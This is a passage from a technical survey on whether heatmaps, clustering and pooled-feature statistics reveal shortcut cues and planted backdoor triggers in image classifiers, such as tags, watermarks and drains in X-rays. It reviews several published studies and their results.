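The broader instructions selected 38 features. Besides drains, these included electrode leads near the shoulders, text and side markers along the top border, and the edge of a black strip at the bottom. Zech and colleagues' heatmaps had highlighted the same sort of small mark as the printed text, which was found here without anyone naming it in advance. With up to eight directions, the retrained classifiers matched or exceeded the 56.0% in several cases.

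Steps 1, 3 and 4 depend on separate patches. The autoencoder learns from them, the language model judges what a feature highlights, and a peak is a maximum over patches. Step 5 uses only pooled vectors, and it works. A version without the autoencoder also works. It uses public drain labels derived from an automatic detector, and the difference between the pooled vectors of X-rays with and without a drain was enough to close most of the gap. The pooled vectors therefore already contained the drain, and the patches were used to find it without labels.

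The search relied on drain labels in two ways. The researchers used them to balance the 600 X-rays in step 4, so that half of the X-rays for each diagnosis showed a drain. Comparing X-rays within a diagnosis could not have isolated the drain in the confounded training data, where every pneumothorax came with one. The researchers also used drain labels to choose the settings, including the number of directions. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

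The corrected accuracy mostly concerns the drain, a long tube that often crosses much of the lung. It doesn't show how much the classifier had relied on the printed text or the electrodes, because the researchers penalised all the directions together and their test groups differed only in diagnosis and drains. Step 2 would also be less likely to retain a rare mark. A label on one X-ray in a hundred would hardly separate the two diagnoses, however distinct its feature was among the patches, whereas a drain that accompanies every positive case separates them perfectly.

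## How reliably do heatmaps expose a small cue?

Researchers used heatmaps to find the copyright tag on the horse pictures and the watermark on the cartons. These successes don't show how often heatmaps miss a cue, because shortcuts that nobody notices go unreported. To measure the misses, researchers can plant a cue in the training pictures, check that the network depends on it, and see whether the heatmaps reveal it.

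### A hospital tag in X-rays of hands

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five stages of bone age, from infancy to post-puberty. In the training data, they added an "MGH" tag to the pre-puberty X-rays. For other networks, the cue was stripes or a blurred background. The researchers repeated the tests with knee X-rays and with photographs of ten dog breeds. They used the spurious score to separate networks that depended on the cue from normal ones, and compared the two groups.

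The four heatmap methods tested all use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The simplest plots the gradient itself. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as a black image gradually turns into the picture. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the output back through the network.

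The researchers scored the maps by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They made these comparisons:

- **Known cue:** a dependent network's map of a tagged picture against an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value means that the method finds the tag.
- **Unknown cue:** a dependent network's map of an untagged picture against a normal network's map of the same picture. A high value means that the map gives no warning.
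- **False alarm:** a normal network's map of a tagged picture against the ideal map. A high value means that the method marks the tag even though the network ignores it.

The table gives the known-cue and false-alarm results for hands and dogs.

| Heatmap method | Hands, dependent network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, dependent network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
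| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag when a tag-dependent network saw a tagged picture. But the normal networks' maps were often nearly as close to the ideal map, and for dogs the plain gradient's map was closer for a normal network than for a dependent one. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. The scores may exaggerate the problem, because the ideal map is blank almost everywhere and a faint map could resemble it without marking the tag strongly.

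The unknown-cue results are harder to interpret. On untagged hands, the similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. By their definition, though, a low similarity means the maps did change. Some of the change may be noise, and comparing two normal networks would show how much. Even a real change might not help the engineer in their example, since she has no normal network to compare with and would have to recognise that a single map looks wrong.

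The methods failed more clearly when the cue was a blurred background. Heatmaps from networks that depended on the blur scored only 0.13 to 0.35 against an ideal map of it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations that don't use heatmaps. TCAV, the concept vector test, detected the tag when they included it among the concepts. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist, the scores didn't differ significantly between normal and dependent networks. Influence functions, which rank training pictures by their effect on the network's error for a test picture, put more tagged pictures near the top for a dependent network. But somebody has to choose a tagged test picture and notice what the top-ranked pictures have in common.

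The ACE method is meant to avoid this problem. It cuts pictures into segments and uses the segments as concepts, so nobody has to propose the tag. In Adebayo and colleagues' test, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

### What people concluded from the explanations

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

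| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Dependent, no warning | Normal, warning | Dependent, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw any kind of explanation rated the dependent networks one point lower than people who saw only predictions. Heatmaps therefore had some effect, but the median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and an auditor who feels neutral about a defective classifier may well approve it. The influential pictures also lowered the rating of normal networks, so they seem to have made people more sceptical in general.

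Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the dependent networks. This fits the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people reading heatmaps did little better than guessing. TCAV has an advantage here because it scores only concepts that someone has chosen, so a high score for the tag already identifies the problem, while people reading a heatmap have to identify it themselves.

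### Different cues suit different heatmaps

Heatmaps have done better in other tests. According to *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023), members of Adebayo's team found in 2020 that many methods could reveal when a classifier used the background to tell birds from dogs. But a background covers much more of the picture than a tag does, and the researchers knew about the background cue beforehand.

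Sun and colleagues planted smaller cues in chest X-rays used to train classifiers to detect an enlarged heart. They added a cue to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training pictures. The cue was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image. The test pictures contained the same cue in the same proportion, so accuracy could not reveal the problem. The classifiers' scores improved as the cue became more common, and the AUC was almost 1 when every positive picture had it.

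The researchers defined a map's sensitivity as the share of the cue's pixels that fall among the top 10% of pixels in the map. A random map would score 0.1 on average. They also measured the correlation between a picture's maps with and without the cue. If the cue changes the prediction, the two maps should differ, so a low correlation is better.

They applied five methods to a ResNet-50. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM use gradients. LIME and SHAP divide the image into patches and estimate each patch's contribution from how the output changes when some patches are hidden. Gifsplanation generates a version of the image that belongs to the opposite class. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that first produces a map for each disease and then predicts from that map.

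SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag but weak at finding the vertical lines. Sun and colleagues explain that a small tag is likely to fit completely inside SHAP's patches. Only Attri-Net produced easily interpretable maps for the lines, and it was the most consistent method across the three cues. Both gradient methods did poorly.

Guided Backpropagation was equally sensitive to the cue whether or not the classifier relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues found that it marked a known tag better than any other method they tried, but it also had the highest false-alarm scores in their tests. They cite earlier work showing that maps of this type hardly depend on the network's higher layers, where much of the decision takes place. Guided Backpropagation probably marks crisp printed letters in almost any network, so it appears to detect reliance on them when the network does use them.

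Sun and colleagues tested the maps only on pictures in which adding the cue changed the prediction. This favoured the maps, and an auditor who doesn't know the cue can't select pictures this way. The selection also complicates their claim that a good method should have a sensitivity of zero when no training picture contained the cue. Even in that case, they scored only pictures whose prediction the cue changed, so the cue did affect the output and a map that marked it would not be wrong.

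### Averaging heatmaps by named region

Reading hundreds of heatmaps takes a long time, but averaging them pixel by pixel blurs a tag that moves around. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average them by named region instead. A segmentation network outlines regions such as "eyes", "mane" and "hooves" in each picture. If A(x,y) is the heatmap's value at a pixel and region i contains Z(i) pixels, the region's entry in the table is

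ā(i) = (1/Z(i)) Σ A(x,y), summed over the pixels in region i

Hinns and Martens take the absolute value of each entry, rank the regions within each picture, and average the entries or ranks over many pictures. They call the result a segment attribution table.

The table has one number per region, but the analysis is still spatially resolved because computing each number requires knowing which pixels belong to the region. If a single region covered the whole picture, averaging would hide the watermark. The table also records each region's location and size, so an analyst can trace a suspicious entry to part of the picture.

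Naming the regions solves two problems with the horse pictures. The ratio of relevance outside the horse to relevance inside it hid the copyright tag because it averaged the tag with the grass and sky. In a segment attribution table, the tag would have its own row. A tag appearing in different corners would also stay in that row, whereas SpRAy would probably divide it among several clusters, as Hinns and Martens point out.

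Dividing a region's total by its number of pixels favours small regions. In one table, the watermark has an average value of 0.0135 per pixel and the mane 0.0051. If the watermark covered 500 pixels and the mane 3,000, their totals would be about 6.8 and 15.3, so the mane would contribute more to the score even though the watermark ranks first per pixel. This bias helps an auditor notice small marks, but the rank doesn't measure how much the network depends on them.

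### Watermarks on zebras

To test whether the tables reveal a rare cue, Hinns and Martens trained small networks to distinguish horses from zebras. They added a watermark to a random corner of some zebra pictures, varying its text but not its size or colour. Each network had a different share of watermarked zebras in its training data. They then computed the tables for watermarked test pictures, using twelve regions, including "watermark".

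The watermark's influence was clear in the tables once 15% of the training zebras had it, but became clear in the accuracy figures only later. At 25%, the watermark's average rank was already about 2.3 out of 12, while accuracy was only 3.6 percentage points higher on the watermarked test pictures than on clean ones. As the share rose further, the rank improved only to about 1.5, but the accuracy gap grew to 50 points. By then the network used only the watermark. It classified every clean picture as a horse, which gave it 50% accuracy, and classified every picture in the watermarked set correctly.

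Networks trained on less extreme data still relied on the zebras' eyes and other real features alongside the watermark, which helps explain why accuracy changed so late. Adding the watermark can't improve accuracy on zebras that a network already recognises without it. Adding it to horses would have been a more sensitive test, because it could turn right answers into wrong ones, and it might have revealed the shortcut as early as the table did.

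The experiment is good evidence that a table can reveal weak reliance on a suspected cue. It doesn't test whether a table can reveal a cue nobody suspected, because Hinns and Martens specified watermarks as a region for the segmentation network, replacing "neck" to make room. An auditor who didn't suspect a watermark would have to use regions chosen by the network, which might not outline the watermark. The 25% success rate of ACE's segmentation is a reason for caution.

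The test pictures also contained far more watermarks than an ordinary collection would. When a cue is rare, its score depends on the method of averaging. Hinns and Martens' "relative" average includes only the pictures in which a region appears, so a watermark on 1% of pictures keeps its high value. Their "absolute" average counts the region as zero, or ranks it last, in pictures where it is missing, so the same watermark would fall to the bottom of the table.

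### How inspection can fail when the map is right

An accurate heatmap can expose a cue only if an auditor views one for a picture that contains it. If a tag appears in 2% of a category's pictures, an auditor who views 30 randomly chosen heatmaps has a 55% chance of seeing no tagged picture. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she would need to view about 150. The horse tag was on about 20% of the pictures, so 14 heatmaps would have given her the same chance. At 150 heatmaps per category, an audit of all 1,000 ImageNet categories would require 150,000.

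Even a heatmap that highlights a tag is evidence about only one picture. As *ExSum* (2022) notes, when people say a model relies on a watermark, they mean it does so in any picture that contains one, and one heatmap cannot show that.

A viewer may find the right place in a heatmap but misunderstand the cue. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiling people in photographs of celebrities. Every photograph had a watermark in the lower right corner, usually bold if the person was smiling and nearly transparent if not. The network responded to the watermark's opacity. The heatmaps clearly highlighted the watermark, but an auditor could easily conclude from them that the network was responding to its presence.

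If the cue is part of the object, the heatmap can look legitimate. In another of Delzer and Bender's datasets, a network must classify microscope images of ovarian follicles as "primordial" or "growing". It should rely on the number of cell layers, but 83% of the primordial follicles are small and 80% of the growing ones are large. The network classified 84.5% of the test images correctly, but only 48.1% in the worst of the four combinations of stage and size. A mask already covers the tissue around each follicle, so a heatmap would highlight the follicle whether the network relied on layers or size.

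A small mark on top of an object poses the same problem as size, although size is not a localized cue. The carton watermark runs across the middle of the picture, where the box usually is. A blurry heatmap would highlight the box, and only a sharper map or a comparison of several pictures would draw attention to the watermark's characters.

### Clustering when examples are scarce

Clustering all the heatmaps, as SpRAy does, is the main way to avoid missing a cue by inspecting the wrong pictures. SpRAy revealed the padding around the aeroplanes after individual heatmaps had not. It can also use relevance scores from deeper layers, where features that overlap in the picture may have separate channels. Delzer and Bender argue that this can reveal cues that are hard to distinguish in an ordinary heatmap, such as a background texture and a colour cast.

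They tested how well clustering works with little data. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation pictures, and the cue matched the label so closely that each rare combination, such as a smiling person with a faint watermark, had only eight training and two validation pictures. A network trained on one version of the smile dataset had 94% validation accuracy, but its average accuracy across the four combinations of smile and watermark was only 48% because it failed on the rare ones.

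Delzer and Bender wanted to use SpRAy to label which pictures contained the cue, because many methods for correcting a network need those labels. Pahde and colleagues identify expert labelling as a major obstacle to such corrections. For each dataset, Delzer and Bender tried different layers, clustering methods and ways of preparing the heatmaps, and sometimes labelled the clusters by hand.

SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine dataset versions. It failed on both versions of a hair-colour task in which the cue was the person's gender, and on one of two versions of a cancer-detection task in which the cue was a hospital's colour cast. It also failed on one of the two versions with the watermark, although the watermark was always in the same corner and heatmaps marked it clearly. Some of the successes required so much tuning that the researchers doubt whether someone who didn't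 already know the cue could have repeated them.

The next table shows how imperfect labels affected the corrections. It gives accuracy on test pictures, averaged over the five usable versions, with the four combinations of label and cue weighted equally. Without correction, this accuracy was 63.7%.

| Correction | With true labels (%) | With SpRAy labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | 69.6 | 65.7 |
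| Giving more weight to the worst combination | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Removing the cue's direction from the activations | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| Penalising sensitivity to the cue's direction | 79.1 | 75.8 |

SpRAy's labels preserved much of the benefit on average, but the results varied widely. For the watermark, penalising sensitivity raised accuracy from 51.3% to 68.7% with true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's. For the follicles, the same method with SpRAy's labels lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%. The averages exclude the four versions for which SpRAy produced no usable labels. Some of the variation may come from the tiny validation sets, because misclassifying one picture in a group of two changes the average over four groups by 12.5 percentage points.

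However, labelling every picture is harder than noticing a cue. An auditor who only wants a warning needs just one odd cluster to prompt a closer look, even if half of the affected pictures are in the wrong group. The study therefore probably underestimates how well SpRAy would work as a warning. But with only eight examples of a rare combination, there may be no visible cluster.

### Checking a suspicion by editing pictures

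Even if most of these objections are right, researchers can still use a heatmap to form a suspicion and then test it by editing pictures. This works well against false alarms. If a normal network's heatmap marks a tag, pasting the tag onto other pictures will rarely change the prediction, and the spurious score will be low. After seeing one tagged picture, a researcher can run this test on hundreds of others without inspecting more heatmaps.

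Editing also helps establish what the cue is. An auditor who suspected the watermark in the smile dataset could vary its opacity without moving it and see from the changing predictions that opacity mattered. Masking would be less informative, because removing the watermark has nearly the same effect as making it transparent. Neither edit can help with a cue that nobody has noticed.

Counterfactual generators can propose the edits themselves. The one that Delzer and Bender used makes small, realistic changes to a picture until the network's prediction changes. For one photograph of an unsmiling person, it made the watermark bolder and left the mouth unchanged. A viewer could compare the two versions to see where the cue was and which property mattered. The changed prediction confirmed the cue's effect on that picture.

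They used such pictures to correct the networks. A second classifier, trained on balanced data as a stand-in for a human expert, identified the generated pictures in which only the cue had changed. The researchers added these to the training data with their original labels. This correction needs no labels for the cue. It averaged 85.0% accuracy on the five versions in the table, the highest of any method, and raised accuracy on the watermark version from 51.3% to 79.6%.

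The method also required the most computation in the comparison, because it involved training an image generator on each dataset and making four counterfactuals for every training and validation image. It didn't always help. On one version of the cancer-detection task, where the cue was the hospital's colour cast, accuracy stayed at 75.4% after the correction.

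## Do pooled features give away a small patch planted on purpose?

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small mark, called the trigger, to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen category, the target class. The trained network handles ordinary images correctly but assigns images with the trigger to the target class. When researchers plant a trigger themselves, they know its size, position and frequency and which images carry it. They can check that the network depends on the trigger by measuring the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class. This is almost the same measure as Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score.

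Two methods from 2018 search for the altered training images using only feature vectors, without heatmaps.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network calls a real speed limit sign and a doctored stop sign "speed limit" for different reasons, and that its activations should differ accordingly. Their method has five steps:

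1. Train the network on the untrusted images.
2. Pass every training image through it and record the last hidden layer's activations as one list of numbers.
3. For each category, compress the lists to 10 numbers each with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions.
4. Split the category's images into two clusters with k-means, which groups each image with the nearer of two centres.
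5. Decide whether either cluster consists of altered images.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when nobody has altered any images. One test compares the clusters' sizes, since clean categories tended to split fairly evenly, while altered images formed a small cluster of their own. Another uses the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when images are much closer to their own cluster than to the other.

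The most reliable test was to retrain the network without one cluster and then use it to classify the removed images. If *l* of these images receive their training label and *p* receive the most common other label, a ratio *l*/*p* below 1 marks the cluster as altered. In the image experiments, the ratio was at most 0.13 for altered clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

Chen and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of some images and labelled each as the next digit up. With 10% of the data altered, clustering the network's features separated altered from genuine images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%, so the small mark was much easier to detect in the network's features.

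They also added a square resembling a sticky note to stop signs in 32×32-pixel images and labelled the images as speed limit signs. The method found every altered image when these made up 15% or 33% of the class. At 10% or less, the network didn't learn the backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can find rarer marks.

Clustering doesn't identify the cue, so Chen and colleagues suggest showing a person a mosaic of each cluster's images, or their average. One mosaic showed stop signs with notes on them. The notes are obvious at a glance, but the person sees whole images with all their spatial detail.

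This also doesn't test averaging specifically. The digit network ends in two fully connected layers, which can give each place in the picture its own weights. Although its last hidden layer has no positions, the network could have learned to respond to the bottom right corner without diluting the signal from it.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for altered images along the direction in which a category's feature vectors vary most. Let r(i) be the vector for image i and r̄ the average over all images with the same label. After subtracting r̄ from every vector, they compute the direction of greatest variation, v, and give each image an outlier score:

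τ(i) = [(r(i) − r̄) · v]²

The method removes the highest-scoring images from every category, including clean ones, and then retrains the network. From each category, it removes 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of altered images. It therefore cleans a dataset without first identifying which category has a problem.

Suppose, for example, that ten images have the label "horse", and each has two features, one for grass and one for the trigger. Four clean images have the values (1, 0), four have (−1, 0), and two altered images have (0, 5). Subtracting the average, (0, 1), puts the clean images at (1, −1) and (−1, −1) and the altered ones at (0, 4). The squared values add up to 8 for grass and 40 for the trigger, so v points along the trigger feature. Each clean image scores 1 and each altered image scores 16. Removing the three highest-scoring images removes both altered ones and one clean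 one.

With a weaker trigger, at (0, 2), the average is (0, 0.4), and the squared deviations from it add up to 6.4 for the trigger, less than the 8 for grass. The direction v now points along the grass feature. Every clean image scores 1 and both altered images score 0, so the altered images look like the most typical pictures in the category.

A rare alteration, like a weak one, adds little variance. If a share ε of the images is altered and their average lies a distance Δ from the clean average, the alteration adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. Meeting this condition takes a distance of about 11 standard deviations when 5% of the images are altered and about 24 when 1% are. The method can also work at shorter distances, but the proof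 doesn't guarantee it.

The tag in the earlier examples shifted one channel's mean by 2.8 standard deviations when positions varied independently. The same shift in 20 independent channels would move the whole vector by 12.5 standard deviations, which is enough for the guarantee at 5% but not at 1%.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs of 32×32 pixels in each of ten categories. The triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L. The researchers added 250 or 500 altered images to a category, equal to 5% or 10% of its original size. In one experiment, adding altered planes labelled as birds moved the average bird vector, whose length was about 79, by only 6.2. But it raised the largest singular value, which measures variation in the direction where the vectors vary most, from 1,194 to 1,613.

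The main results with 250 altered images follow a clear pattern:

| Triggered test images assigned to the target class | Altered training images left after removal |
|---|---|
| 74.2% | 57 |
| 83.3% | 24 |
| 88.8% | 10 |
| 89.8% | 7 |
| 97.9% to 99.8% (four triggers) | 0 |

The more completely the network had learned the trigger, the better the method removed it. The paper's additional results mostly fit this pattern, though in one case the method left only one altered image even though the trigger's success rate was only 87.8%. Even when 57 altered images remained, retraining reduced the success rate to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

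Patch size seems to matter partly because it affects learning. With 250 altered images, neither of the paper's two illustrated single-pixel triggers reached a 90% success rate. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also gives the single pixel on CIFAR-10 as an example of altered and clean images not separating well in feature space.

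As with activation clustering, the raw pixels were not enough. The feature vectors came from the second-to-last residual unit, before the network's final pooling, and the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers averaged that layer's grid or flattened it. The outlier score doesn't use positions in either case, but the analysis is strictly pooled only if they averaged the grid.

### Later evaluations

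*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about averages. They measured how far triggered images separate from clean ones in the second-to-last layer, which in a standard ResNet-18 holds the channel means. The table gives their results for a simple patch at two poisoning rates, the share of training images altered. Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette are reduced versions of ImageNet.

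| Dataset | Success rate at 5% | Silhouette at 5% | Success rate at 0.3% | Silhouette at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.51 | 100% | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 0.51 | 99.8% | 0.46 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.97% | 0.30 | 94.0% | 0.46 |
| Imagenette | 100% | 0.59 | 86.7% | 0.26 |

The patch remained visible in the pooled features when only 0.3% of images had it (150 images on CIFAR-10). Separation usually weakened at this lower rate, but it increased on Tiny-ImageNet. It also depended on the network. With the patch in 5% of CIFAR-10 images, the silhouette score was 0.52 for VGG16 but only 0.26 for a small vision transformer, although the patch worked every time in both.

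Tajalli and colleagues already knew which images had the patch and measured how well the two groups separated, so these scores are not detection rates. An auditor would have to discover the groups first. The scores also come from a t-SNE plot, which can make clusters look more distinct than they are in the original features. Separation in feature space varies from one trigger to another and is not guaranteed.

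Tests of defences are less encouraging. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran about 2,800 experiments. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on the full ImageNet. In the new experiments, spectral signatures often preserved accuracy on clean images but left the backdoor working. On ImageNet, only the Metasift defence removed backdoors and kept the networks accurate.

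These failures are probably weak evidence about rare tags. The averages cover five kinds of attack, most of which don't use a plain patch, and the poisoning rates refer to the whole dataset. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories with 500 training images each, so a rate of 5% means 2,500 altered images. If they all receive the same label, they outnumber that category's genuine images five to one, but the spectral signatures method relies on altered images being a minority.

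According to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), a rare trigger can appear often enough for a network to learn it but still be too weak for a detector to find. The paper covers detectors that examine a trained network without its training images, but the way the outlier score is calculated raises the same concern.

### Can people identify the trigger?

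Clustering needs training images that contain the trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, also tested tools that generate their own images, and measured whether people could name the trigger from them. They planted twelve triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

- **Patches:** a smiley, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry, pasted at random places.
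- **Styles:** whole pictures redrawn in the texture of jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain.
- **Natural objects:** photographs that already contained a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut, with a changed label.

The patches measured 64×64 pixels in a 224×224 picture, about 8% of its area or four cells of the feature grid, which is larger than a typical copyright tag. Each appeared in one of every 3,000 training images, or roughly 430 in all. This made them common within their class. The smiley, which changed any picture's label to "bullfrog", was in about a quarter of all the images with that label.

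The researchers first ran 16 heatmap methods on pictures that contained a patch and measured how well each map matched the patch's outline. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector. This is a strict test, because a map that marks only the smiley's eyes would score poorly even though it would show a viewer where to look.

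They then tested nine image-generating tools. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten generated images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best tools generated patches that push the network towards the target class, while constraining them to look like natural images. Even with these tools, people chose correctly less than half the time on average.

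Casper and colleagues doubled each of the 2,048 pooled channel means in turn, found the ten channels that raised the target class's score most on average, and generated images for them. This was less effective than generating images for the target class itself. They suggest that several channels together recognise a trigger and that many of the selected channels were unrelated to it.

The way channels were selected may also have been at fault. Singla and Feizi measured a channel's importance by how much the score rises when the channel's mean is doubled, which equals the mean times its weight. Casper and colleagues computed this on validation pictures, which presumably lacked the trigger. A channel that responds only to the smiley would have a mean near zero on those pictures, so its measured importance would also be near zero.

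Pooled vectors were more useful for naming the planted patches. The tool SNAFUE generates patches that fool the network, computes their pooled vectors, and searches about 265,000 natural images for those with the most similar vectors. It then pastes the 300 best matches into other pictures and keeps the ten that fool the network best. Each candidate fills the network's whole input when the tool computes its vector, so averaging hardly dilutes it. SNAFUE was among the best tools. When the researchers put the four real patches among the candidates, it retrieved the right one in two cases.

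No tool helped people recognise the styles, although these triggers worked on 82% to 100% of test pictures, about as often as the patches. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the same split between the styles and the other triggers after a public contest on the same network. By then, every patch and natural object could be revealed by at least one tool, but the styles were still hard to detect.

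Local triggers were thus easier to identify than diffuse ones, although dilution by averaging would suggest the opposite. Identifying a trigger is a different task from flagging it. Averaging makes a small cue harder to flag, but once a tool has generated a picture of the trigger, a strawberry is easier to recognise than a texture. Most of the tools also generate patches or objects, which suits them to local triggers.

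The contest included four secret triggers, all natural objects, and two entries identified all of them. One of those entries, TextCAVs, builds concept vectors from words instead of example pictures. It lists the concepts that the altered network is much more sensitive to than the original. An auditor looking for an accidental shortcut in ImageNet would have no unaffected network to compare against.

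### When the label agrees with the picture

Some of this evidence applies to accidental shortcuts. Once a network relies on a small mark, the mark can change the pooled feature vector enough for a simple statistic to pick out the affected images, even when the same statistic fails on raw pixels. But the label on an image with a planted trigger contradicts the rest of the picture, which makes the image easier to detect. This is usually not true of images with an accidental tag.

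Chen and colleagues think their method works because the features of altered images resemble those of the class they came from, just as a stop sign with a note on it still looks like a stop sign, and the network has learned to keep that class apart from the target class. They tested the method by merging 7s, 8s and 9s into one category and adding altered 4s, 5s and 6s. The clusters separated altered from genuine digits with 99.9% accuracy rather than dividing the 7s, 8s and 9s, which the network did not need to tell apart because they shared a label.

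A horse picture with a copyright tag is still a horse picture, so its features differ from those of other horse pictures only because of the tag and whatever tends to accompany it. The tag may also have a weaker effect than a planted trigger, since it doesn't have to overcome contrary evidence. Suppose a car picture scores 10 for "car" and 2 for "horse". A trigger must close a gap of 8 points to change the answer, while a tag on a real horse can help by adding 1.2. If both act along the same direction, the trigger moves the vector almost seven times as far and, at the same frequency, adds about 44 times as much variance. Nothing in the training pictures requires an accidental tag to have a strong effect, though some do, as when a tag made a classifier label a Ferrari a "horse".

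Chen and colleagues' best test for altered clusters would miss an accidental tag, because it detects wrong labels and the tagged horses are labeled correctly. If an auditor removed the tagged horses and retrained, the new network would probably still classify most of them as horses. The ratio *l*/*p* would then be well above 1, and the cluster would count as genuine.

Planting a cue doesn't by itself create this conflict. Researchers planted hospital tags to test heatmaps, and captions to test concept vectors, without changing the labels. Running both 2018 methods on the pooled features of networks trained on such images, with tags of varying size and frequency, would test for accidental shortcuts better than another backdoor experiment would. Abad and colleagues note that defence studies rarely use altered images that keep their correct labels.

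Training on a trigger may also make it easier to detect. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined triggers that a search had found in ordinary networks, where nobody had planted them. When the researchers mixed triggered images into sets of clean ones, activation clustering's silhouette scores did not distinguish the mixed sets from the clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher. Because these triggers came from a search, they may not behave like a tag that appeared in thousands of training images. Casper and colleagues likewise caution that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association, which may make the trigger much easier to find than a real fault.
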